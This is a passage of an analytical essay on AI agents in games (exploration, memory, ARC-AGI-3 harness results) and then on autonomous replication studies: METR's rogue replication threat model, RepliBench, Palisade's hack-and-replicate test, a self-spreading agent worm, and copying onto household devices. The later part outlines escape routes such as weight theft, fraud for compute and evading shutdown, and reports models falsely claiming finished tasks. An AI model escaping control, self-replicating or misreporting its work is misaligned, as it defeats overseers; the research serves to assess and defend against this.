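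Programs also give an agent both exact information about the world and the ability to act through code, two advantages that a good experiment would separate. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) describes a test without the exact information. A model plays a game briefly to learn how it works, then writes one program that extracts the game's state from raw screen images and another that plays. The test also includes checks to trace a failure to a particular part of this process. A similar test in *Minecraft* would show how well the Gemini agents' programs work when they have to find the ore from screen images.

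A game's interface affects how much we can learn about autonomous replication from the result. An agent can rent servers and copy files mostly with text commands and programs, so trouble using a mouse or reading a picture in a game is weak evidence that it would fail at replication. The Gemini run is closer in form to that work, but Mineflayer reports everything around the agent, even what is behind walls, and a hosting company's computers would not provide such complete information.

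**Teamwork** wasn't necessary to win, since Claude Opus 5 won alone, though with tools a person had made for it. It clearly helped at times, as in the rescue of the twelve eyes. It also caught errors that might otherwise have become false notes. When janesick reported returning with twelve portions of blaze powder one second after burning to death, gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. The critic on Claude's *Pokémon* stream, like gyldenia, was a second copy of the model it was checking, but it sometimes gave wrong advice. One difference may be that gyldenia was in the game and had its own information to check janesick's claim against. Without a run by a single Gemini agent with the same tools, nobody can say how much time the other three saved.

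All these agents started with relevant knowledge. Gemini's training data included text about *Minecraft* and Mineflayer, and Lumine 2 had trained on thousands of hours of other games. Faldor and colleagues state that their run does not test whether an agent can play a game it has never seen.

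## Unfamiliar games: separating exploration from memory

Language models are trained on walkthroughs and wikis for *Pokémon Red*, *NetHack* and *Minecraft*, so a sceptic can object that they finish these games by recalling what other people found out. An agent working somewhere nobody has written about would not have that help.

Much of an agent's score can come from recalling its training data. *MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on research tasks in which they have to pick up facts from documents and use them several steps later. Leading models scored 0.70 to 0.85 out of 1 without any memory of the documents, because they already knew the answers from training. When the researchers replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones, the score without memory fell almost to zero. An equivalent test for games would use invented rules, so that agents couldn't rely on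 rules they had learned in training.

### Four environments with hidden rules

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *OdysseyArena*, published 120 tasks of this kind in February. The agent knows its goal and its permitted actions, but has to learn from experience how the environment responds. There are four environments:

- In Turn On Lights, switching one light may also change others, according to hidden logical rules. The agent has 200 steps to get them all on.
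- In AI Trading, the agent buys and sells shares whose prices depend on hidden factors, with daily news as an unreliable hint.
- In Energy Dispatch, it runs a power grid on which wind and solar output follow unannounced cycles. Repeated shortages or overspending end the run.
- In Repo System, it installs software packages until a program works. Installing one package can change or remove another.

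The best of more than 15 models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded in 44.17% of its runs on Turn On Lights, compared with 81.67% for people. It came closer to people on Repo System, with 65.83% compared with 77.5%. On Energy Dispatch, it averaged 30% and people averaged 25%, although people solved more of the tasks at least once in four attempts.

When Xu, Yan and colleagues told the models the hidden rules of Turn On Lights, the leading ones succeeded almost every time. They could plan well enough once they knew how the lights worked. But an agent that has the rules doesn't need to explore or to remember its experiments, so this comparison doesn't show whether the models explored badly or forgot what they had found.

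The researchers read 47 of Gemini 3 Pro's failed runs. They found poor exploration in 38, usually because the model settled on a mediocre strategy without testing alternatives. In 27, the model found the relevant evidence but failed to use it later. In 13, it kept repeating invalid actions despite clear error messages, and it planned badly in only 2. A run could show several faults, and at least 18 of the 47 must have combined poor exploration with a memory failure, since 38 and 27 add up to 65. Telling the two apart also takes judgement, because an agent that forgets a result and repeats the experiment looks, in a transcript, like one that explores badly.

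The harness probably made the memory problems worse. To save space, it kept each model's actions and the environment's responses but dropped the model's earlier reasoning. A model that had worked out that light 3 depends on light 7 would see the old switch positions on its next turn but would have to work out the rule again.

### Classifying errors move by move

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule instead of a reader's judgement to classify every move. Exploration here means looking for new information, and exploitation means acting on information the agent already has.

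Their agent walks around a grid, seeing only which neighbouring squares are open. Some squares hold tasks with meaningless names like ZLXP, and a task may require the agent to complete others first. The agent wins by completing one particular task, the goal. At any moment it has up to two kinds of useful destination: squares it has seen but not entered, and pending tasks, which it has found and is now able to complete. These determine what it should do:

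| Situation | Required action |
|---|---|
| No task is pending | explore |
| The goal is pending | exploit |
| Other tasks are pending and no unexplored squares remain | exploit |
| Other tasks are pending and unexplored squares remain | either |

A move that takes the agent no closer to any useful destination is an error. This rule alone would miss an agent pacing between two destinations, since every step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also calculate a staleness score for the moves since the agent last made progress:

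*S* = (*E* − *V* + 1) + Σ max(*m* − 2, 0).

*V* is the number of different squares the agent has visited in that time, and *E* is the number of different links it has used between them, so *E* − *V* + 1 counts closed loops. The sum runs over all these squares and links, and *m* is how often the agent has used each one. When there are several useful destinations, a move that raises *S* is an error even if it gets closer to one of them. An agent pacing between two squares makes its first error of this kind when it crosses the link a third time. An error counts as an exploration error if the agent needed to explore, as an exploitation error if it needed to exploit, and as both if either would have been acceptable.

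Across 13 models, the exploration error rate strongly predicted success (R² = 0.947, where 1 is a perfect fit), while the exploitation error rate predicted almost nothing (R² = 0.006). The test's design explains part of this difference, because an agent that never finds the tasks can't complete them and has few chances to make exploitation errors.

The most informative test gave two models an organised record of the squares they had visited, the squares they had not, and the tasks they had found. The record contained only what the agent had already observed. With it, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9%, and its exploration error rate fell from 0.172 to 0.030. Both error rates fell by more than four-fifths, so most of what looked like bad exploration was a failure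 to keep track of earlier observations.

One sentence telling GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%, so the model could explore better than it did by default.

Park and colleagues also tested the sceptic's objection directly by replacing the meaningless names with steps in cooking pasta. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25% and made more exploration errors, apparently because the familiar words led it to act on what it had already found instead of looking further. Claude's search for a way around Mt. Moon also showed that familiarity doesn't always help.

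The form of the record also matters. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) describes agents that move around an image of a handwritten digit, seeing only part of it at a time. Notes in ordinary text did not stop them from walking in circles. A grid map reduced repeat visits, but even with one, 46.1% of GPT-5.6 Terra's moves on the harder level were revisits. Agents that kept every image but no text record often stopped searching too early.

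### Exploration failures that better records don't fix

An agent can remember everything and still search badly. In one task in *Failing to Explore* (2026), a model looks for the highest point on a hidden landscape by querying the height of one location at a time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and now old model, often found a minor peak early and spent most of its remaining queries nearby. Simple programs that divided their queries between exploring and exploiting beat all the models tested.

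*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) reports a related problem in newer models. Each model had to find the best of many candidates using noisy measurements, and three of the five wasted measurements by re-testing candidates too often. The researchers tried a different aid for each possible cause:

- a table of every candidate's readings, in case the models were losing track
- an explanation of how the problem was built, in case they didn't know where to look
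- a menu of ten untested candidates, in case they had run out of ideas

They concluded that the models were running short of new candidates worth trying, which a better memory would not supply. The other two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not re-test too much, so the weakness isn't common to all language models.

Training can contribute to weak exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents wander through simulated environments without a task and measured the share of important places and objects they found. Qwen3-4B, another small model, found 28.5%, but only 18.8% after reinforcement learning had trained it to complete tasks. Rewarding a model for finishing quickly may teach it not to look around, which would be a serious handicap in a game with unknown rules.

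### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 gives the agent less information than OdysseyArena does, leaving out even the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of small puzzle games that the foundation's own studio built for the benchmark. Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, which a language model receives as text. Depending on the game, the agent can use up to five keys, click on a square or undo its last move. Nothing changes while the agent thinks. Every game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial.

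The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". A player can still use very general expectations, such as that objects continue to exist and that some of them bounce. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Like *Montezuma's Revenge*, the games were also meant to be hard to solve by random play. Except in some tutorials, the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve less than once in 10,000 attempts.

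There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, of which 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 are for a competition. The public games are easier, and anyone can build an agent for them knowing what they contain, so scores on public and hidden games are not comparable.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs, compared with people playing for the first time. For each completed level it is

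*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²,

where *a* is the agent's number of actions and *h* is the number used by a somewhat better than average person among those who finished the level. Uncompleted levels score zero. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose a game has six levels that each take a person 20 actions, and an agent completes the first three in 20, 40 and 40. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, and its score for the game is

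(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 2.25/21, or about 11%.

Because the score squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions, an agent that finished every level but took three times as many actions as the human baseline would score only 11%. A low score can therefore mean either that an agent got stuck or that it finished levels using too many actions.

The foundation says that people can solve all the games, but a typical person would not finish every one. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48%.

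### From under 1% to 100%

In March 2026 no leading model reached 1% on the hidden games. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%.

Systems closer to the old Atari agents had already made some progress. A reinforcement learner won a preview competition in 2025 with a score of 12.58%. It predicted which actions would change the picture, which is similar to a curiosity bonus. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had reached, much like Go-Explore's archive, and scored 6.71%. That competition used only three hidden games, so the scores can't be compared directly with those from March, but they suggest that systematic search could make some progress without any knowledge of language.

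Poor perception might also have held the language models back, since they had to read each picture as a grid of 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees, citing a public game on which Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. However, that harness let the model write Python code to search and transform its record of the game, and such code can also pick out the objects in a grid. The result shows that the text contained enough information to play well, but not that the model could see the objects unaided. The harness was also not a general solution, since Opus 4.6 still scored 0.0% with it on another game.

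In May, ARC Prize staff read 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model". The model correctly noticed what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked.

Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red*, a famous game lasting many hours, in the same month. Yet it was almost helpless in unfamiliar games that take most people a few minutes. This contrast is the best evidence for the sceptic's objection, but the harnesses were also very different. On the *Pokémon* stream, Opus 4.7 kept files of notes, stored screenshots and had no step limit.

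In July, OpenAI found that the ARC-AGI-3 harness was discarding much of what OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had worked out. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI sells the service that provides these settings, so it had an interest in the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, nevertheless accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as fair, provided that testers state the settings and the cost.

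By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between turns in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

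Astra described the games in its own shorthand. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes an ARC Prize post that gives the example "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which records the level, the direction a central hub faces and the length of a moving part. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the system impressive but said nobody yet knew how robust this ability was.

GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the Provider Adapter in November (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). With the Standard harness, it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the same harness (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026).

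These results largely answer the objection about famous games. Astra could not have read a walkthrough of the hidden games, and it learned their rules in fewer actions than most people. It may still have practised on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation warns that a developer could train a model on many imitation games, and suspects that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC tests. Gemini 3, for example, used those tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned it. Such practice would make a model familiar with the genre, but the model would still have to discover the rules of each new game.

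### What the gap between the two harnesses means

The headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% mixes two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (own notes) | Provider Adapter (reasoning preserved) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
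| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

With the same model, games and effort, and no help with exploring, preserving Astra's reasoning raised its score by 36 to 60 points. Many of its wasted actions in the Standard harness must therefore have come from losing its earlier thinking or recording it badly. Someone who saw only the Standard runs could easily have concluded that Astra was a mediocre explorer.

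The effect of reasoning effort supports the same conclusion. More thinking helped Astra a great deal when it had only its notes, but made almost no difference when it kept its reasoning. In the Standard harness, Astra probably had to work out much of the game again on every turn, and more effort let it do so more reliably. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol spent less time thinking before each action once it could see its earlier thoughts.

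The scoring rule exaggerates the gap, though. If Astra finished every level and was equally inefficient on all of them, a score of 62.7% would mean it took about 26% more actions than the human baseline, because (1/1.26)² is about 0.63. It might instead have played most levels perfectly and failed some completely. These possibilities have very different implications for an agent working alone, but they can produce the same average score.

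The gap also reflects more than memory. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning preserved, so the Provider Adapter resembles the conditions Astra learned in, while the Standard harness requires it to work in an unfamiliar way. Astra may have had little practice writing notes that would be all it remembered on a later turn. The Provider Adapter also combines preserved reasoning with compaction, and ARC Prize published no results for either one separately. A useful experiment would give Astra its full record of moves without the reasoning, then the reasoning without compaction, and then an organised file for its notes.

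Some evidence suggests that better notes could close part of the gap. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open Qwen model and run on a single graphics card. The agent keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the scripts it can reuse and the hypotheses it has ruled out. Recording the rejected hypotheses should help it avoid trying them again. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, above Astra's 62.7%, although the two results come from different sets of games.

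*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the harness's role in the 99.9% score. Preserved reasoning helps only if the model's reasoning is good. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same two advantages in July, preserved reasoning and compaction, but scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored about 99% on the harder hidden ones.

Sol still played badly when it kept its reasoning, scoring only 38.3%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes a more elaborate harness called Schema, which makes a model write the rules of a game as a program and check that program against everything that has happened so far. The model must revise the program if it would have predicted a different result from the one the model saw, and only then can the model use it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35%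 on the public games. That score is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score. But the jump from 38.3% suggests that Sol's remaining problem was holding on to false theories, the failure that ARC Prize had found in GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Schema catches such errors by checking each theory against the record, which simply remembering more doesn't do.

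### Which bottlenecks language-model agents share

Language-model agents share some of the bottlenecks that held back the Atari agents, avoid others and have several of their own.

| Bottleneck | Atari reinforcement learners | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of promising places (detachment) | yes | yes, when notes or history disappear |
| Settling for a poor strategy | yes | yes, though less in the newest models |
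| Reaching the first reward only by chance | yes | mostly avoided |
| Failing to get back to a promising place (derailment) | yes, because of random actions | mostly avoided |
| Losing conclusions already reached | no | yes |
| Treating false conclusions as facts | no | yes |
| Knowing a rule but not applying it | no | yes |

**Detachment** is the clearest shared problem and the easiest to fix. For both kinds of agent, the remedy is a reliable record of where the agent has been and what it has left to try. Go-Explore's archive and the record that Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 serve this purpose in much the same way.

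Settling for a poor strategy is harder to fix with software. The agents that stood still in *Pitfall*, the model that kept asking about a minor peak and Gemini 3 Pro in *OdysseyArena* all stopped looking for something better too soon. An agent can see from a record that it has tried the same thing forty times, but it still has to think of something new. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that the best models of late 2026 can do this in short games, but the days it spent on potatoes in *Minecraft* suggest that they don't always do it in long ones.

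Language models largely avoid the bottleneck that made *Montezuma's Revenge* famous, which was having to find the first reward by chance. A language model can guess what an unfamiliar object does and test the guess in a few moves. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra beat most people on levels designed so that random play would almost never solve them. In famous games, models also had specific facts about the game to draw on, but the ARC-AGI-3 results show that a strong model can manage with general knowledge and reasoning.

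They also mostly avoid derailment, because they don't have to mix random actions into a route they already know. They can still give up their position by choice, as Claude did with DIG in *Pokémon Red*.

Language models fail in new ways because of the same abilities that help them avoid the old failures. They form theories about a game, and they can lose a theory between turns or save a false one to a file and trust it for days. They can also fail to use what they know, as GPT-4o did when it ignored its knowledge of food safety in *NetHack*. Atari agents had no theories or such knowledge, so they could not fail in these ways. These failures have more to do with managing beliefs than with reaching new places, and they need different remedies from the ones that worked on Atari: preserving the model's reasoning, testing its notes against what happened, and turning important rules into code that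 runs every time.

ARC-AGI-3 does not test agents on long, unfamiliar games where mistakes are hard to undo. Half of the human attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes, and many mistakes added only a few extra actions. The *NetHack* win took more than 37,000 turns on a single life, but Astra could read the rules in the source code. A harder version of *OdysseyArena*, with hidden rules and tasks of more than 1,000 steps, comes closer to testing an agent on a game that is both unfamiliar and long. An agent that did well there, with no way to undo its mistakes, would have passed a much stricter test than any game has provided in 2026.

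## Direct tests of autonomous replication

Games give only indirect evidence about whether an AI system could survive without people running it. Since 2023, researchers have also tested this directly by giving agents some of the tasks that survival would require, on closed networks, and counting how often they succeed. The results are relevant to the second premise of the argument from games, that surviving outside human control takes the same exploration and memory as a long game.

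### METR's threat model

A threat model is a stated chain of events by which harm could occur, with the abilities and conditions each step needs. METR published one for autonomous replication in 2024, under the title *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. In outline, the chain is:

1. An AI model gets outside its developer's control, for example because someone steals it or because it escapes.
2. It obtains money and computing power.
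3. It uses them to run more copies of itself.
4. The copies avoid shutdown for long enough to do serious harm.

METR took the threat seriously because it found no step clearly out of reach for a capable agent. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an automatically written summary of the post, METR thought such agents could earn a lot from existing kinds of fraud and get many GPUs, the chips that run large models, without buying them legitimately. It also thought authorities probably couldn't shut down groups of agents that stayed hidden.

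METR nevertheless gave a dedicated replication test lower priority than tests of general autonomy and adaptability. This choice is reasonable because an agent that can earn money, manage servers and recover from setbacks for weeks could use those abilities for many harmful purposes, and a test of general abilities covers them all. But an agent might learn to copy itself in easy, well-documented conditions long before it is generally autonomous, and a general test could miss this.

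### Two kinds of copying

An AI system can copy itself in two ways, which differ in how hard they are and in who can stop them.

One way for an agent to replicate is to copy its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so the copy no longer depends on the developer. But the receiving machine needs powerful GPUs and enough space for the weights, which take up about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model from Alibaba. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI also keep the weights of their main models secret, so an agent running on Claude would have to steal them first.

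In the other, the agent copies only its instructions, notes and harness, and the copy sends its requests to the same model on the provider's servers. These files are small enough to run on almost any computer. But the provider can see the requests and close the account, which stops every copy that relies on it.

Instructions can spread between agents even when no model is copied and no new software is involved. Many agents keep files of instructions and memories and reread them each time they start. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes how text in such a file can influence what an agent does next, including what it passes on to other agents through shared channels.

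An agent might also move from one kind of dependence to the other. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that agents at Irregular, a company that tests AI security, switched the model they ran on without being told to. If an agent could do this after losing its account, its notes and goals would survive on a different model, perhaps an open one that no provider can switch off, but it would be only as capable as that model.

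### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, broke replication into parts in 2025. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, worked backwards from a successful replication to the abilities it would need, and split these until each was small enough to test. They ended up with 86 tasks in 20 families. (The published abstract says 201 families, evidently because a footnote number ran into the 20, since 86 tasks can't fill 201 families.)

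The tasks fall into four domains. UK AISI's *RepliBench* page describes how the models did in each:

| Domain | What the agent has to do | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | get a model's weights out of a protected system | succeeded against simple security, struggled against more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | acquire money or computing power | good at renting servers and making payments, failed identity checks |
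| Replicating onto compute | install a working copy on new machines | often struggled, especially when the copy had to make a further copy |
| Persistence | keep access to those machines and avoid human control for long periods | struggled to set up agents that would keep running reliably |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which won only three badges in *Pokémon Red*, was the best model tested. It scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when the researchers used only the hardest version of each task.

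Those scores are less impressive than they sound because they use pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. As with Claude's repeated attempts at obstacles in *Pokémon Red*, many tries can make up for a low chance on each. If the attempts are independent, a 6.7% chance per attempt is enough for a score of 50%. An agent with that chance at each of four steps would complete all four about once in 50,000 runs if allowed one attempt per step, and about once in 16 if allowed ten. The consequences of a failed attempt therefore matter a great deal, and the benchmark doesn't measure them. An agent that fails an identity check may be able to try elsewhere, while one that sets off an alarm during a theft may lose everything.

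Other features of the test made the models look less capable than they were. Some noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. Others skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical, stopped early, or reported that they had finished when they had done nothing. AISI also expected the identity check to become easier to pass soon, because better image generators came out after the tests.

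Persistence was the most serious gap. An agent can rent a server in an afternoon, but to survive it has to pay the bills, repair whatever breaks and replace lost machines without help. The models struggled with an earlier step, building a deployment that could run for long without them. A benchmark of short tasks provides little evidence about whether an agent could then maintain that deployment for months.

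RepliBench also can't show that an agent is able to replicate, because it doesn't test whether the agent can carry out all the steps in order. AISI designed it to show that a model probably can't replicate if it fails some of the necessary tasks. That reasoning was sound for the models of early 2025, but it gets weaker with each task that newer models pass. AISI later reported that success in its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

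### Palisade's end-to-end test

In earlier experiments, agents copied models onto machines that researchers had already given them access to. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI, combined the steps by requiring the agent to break into the machine before copying the model onto it (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026).

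Each run used two simulated computers on an isolated network. The agent started on one, with a prompt to break into the other and set up a working copy of a model there. It had ordinary command-line tools and no human help. A run counted as a success only if the newly installed model answered requests.

The Claude and GPT agents ran on their companies' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The Qwen agents installed their own weights.

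| Model running the agent | Refused | Working copy, when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

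Anthropic's models went from 6% to 81% in the nine months between the releases of Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. OpenAI's went from 0% to 33% in seven months. The samples are small, but chance can't account for changes of this size. The 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6.

Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring what a model can do, but it overstates how often the model would do it when asked. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate drops from 33% to 15%. Refusals offer little protection with open models, however, because anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

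The earlier Claude models struggled mainly with the steps after breaking in. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs that it did not refuse, but got a copied model to answer in only 6. Most of the later improvement came in the long, fiddly work of moving the files and getting the model to run.

Memory limits did affect the Qwen agents. Air and colleagues gave them a second agent to do the installing, so that the first would not fill its context window before the job was finished. Runs that failed after this handover usually did so because a context window still filled up or the transfer took too long. Replication therefore draws on one of the abilities that failed in the game streams, but splitting the work between two agents reduced the problem enough for a third of Qwen3.6-27B's runs to succeed.

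The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. A copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded against a new target in 9% of the runs that it did not refuse, and a copy of that copy succeeded in 6%. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and spread through three others in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

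Whether copies like these would multiply depends on how long each one lasts. If an attempt at making a new copy succeeds with probability *p*, and a copy makes *n* attempts before someone shuts it down, it leaves *np* new copies on average. The population grows only if

*np* > 1.

Each copy needs at least four attempts at a success rate of 33%, and 17 at 6%. Air and colleagues found that a replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so even 17 attempts would fit into a day. But this calculation doesn't account for the limited supply of targets as easy as the ones in the study.

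### How far the Palisade result goes

Air and colleagues deliberately made the targets weak. Each had a single, fairly simple flaw and none of the defences that companies normally add, and each stored login details where real systems rarely keep them. The prompt also told the agent which machine to attack. On the open internet, the agent would have to find a reachable, vulnerable machine with a large enough GPU. The researchers think finding one would probably be the main obstacle, but they did not test it.

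Outside experts made similar objections. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes a security expert, O'Reilly, who pointed out that malware has copied itself for decades, though as far as he knew nobody had yet done this in the wild with a language model. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the system "a worm with a planner attached", a worm being a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence thought the agent had carried out a series of fairly standard break-in tasks. He worried more about criminals using such agents than about a leading model roaming the internet, which he considered infeasible because of the hardware it would need.

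Live Science adds that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that companies working on AI move files of that size all the time, and that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. Both sides may be right, because most machines with suitable GPUs belong to organisations that routinely make such transfers, and those organisations are only a small part of the internet.

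Air and colleagues distinguish capability, whether a system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it would try. Their agents were following orders, so the study measures only capability. On propensity, they cite mixed results from other researchers. In one set of experiments, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they controlled a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running, but AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. Propensity hardly matters if a criminal deploys the agent, since the criminal supplies the goal.

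### A week on a larger network

A Canadian and British team tested something closer to persistence in June 2026. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an open model small enough to run on one GPU. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and household devices, and let it run for seven days without human help. They repeated the experiment 15 times.

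On average, the worm gained control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm used both kinds of copying. Machines with a GPU received the model's weights, and weaker ones received only the agent software, which queried a copy of the model elsewhere on the network. Because the worm ran its own copies of the model, no company could have cut it off by closing an account.

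Import AI (2026), a newsletter, breaks the result into stages: the worm found about 80% of the weaknesses, exploited about 53% of those, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where it had gained control, with ready-made tools to help. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 37% for a full attack. The worm probably reached more of the network than that because it had a week to try again.

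Guan and colleagues write that small models doing this kind of work typically repeat an approach that has already failed, lose a password from the context window before they need it, and forget which machine they are connected to. Most of these failures resemble ones seen in Claude's *Pokémon* stream. The harness compensated with an organised memory that kept discoveries from one step to the next, separate phases for different parts of the job, and reference information supplied when the model needed it. With that help, the worm exploited three security flaws disclosed after the model's training had ended, by reading the public notices about them.

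This is the best evidence so far against the second premise. A small model with poor memory spread for a week because its harness stored information for it. The conditions were easy, though, because the team gave every machine common weaknesses and did not design the worm to hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the result as stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. It also notes that ordinary measures, such as isolating machines, cancelling stolen passwords and installing updates, would still interrupt the spread.

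### Cheap household devices

If replication always needed expensive GPUs, defenders could concentrate on the places that have them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether it does and concluded that small models may be only months away from being able to spread across devices such as television boxes and smart ovens.

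*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports an experiment that connected 15 television boxes, costing about $55 each, and divided a 26-billion-parameter model among them. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, an agent would take more than 20 minutes to write a 500-token plan for its next step.

Another experiment used eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four out of five trials. But GLM-5.2 is much larger than models suited to such hardware. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

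When small models could leave notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model on a device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. A group of agents can thus improve by sharing lessons, without any change to the model.

Nolan also reports an objection from Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, who said the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers' software started the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the devices required no login. Zhou and Freeman accept that the missing login makes their replication results an upper bound, and Saxton quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". With only five trials, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about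 28% to 99%.

They expect a replicator of this kind to spread slowly, doubling every few days. At one doubling every three days, it would take a month to spread from one device to a thousand. That leaves time to respond, but the owners of infected television boxes are unlikely to notice it or know how to remove it.

### Real incidents

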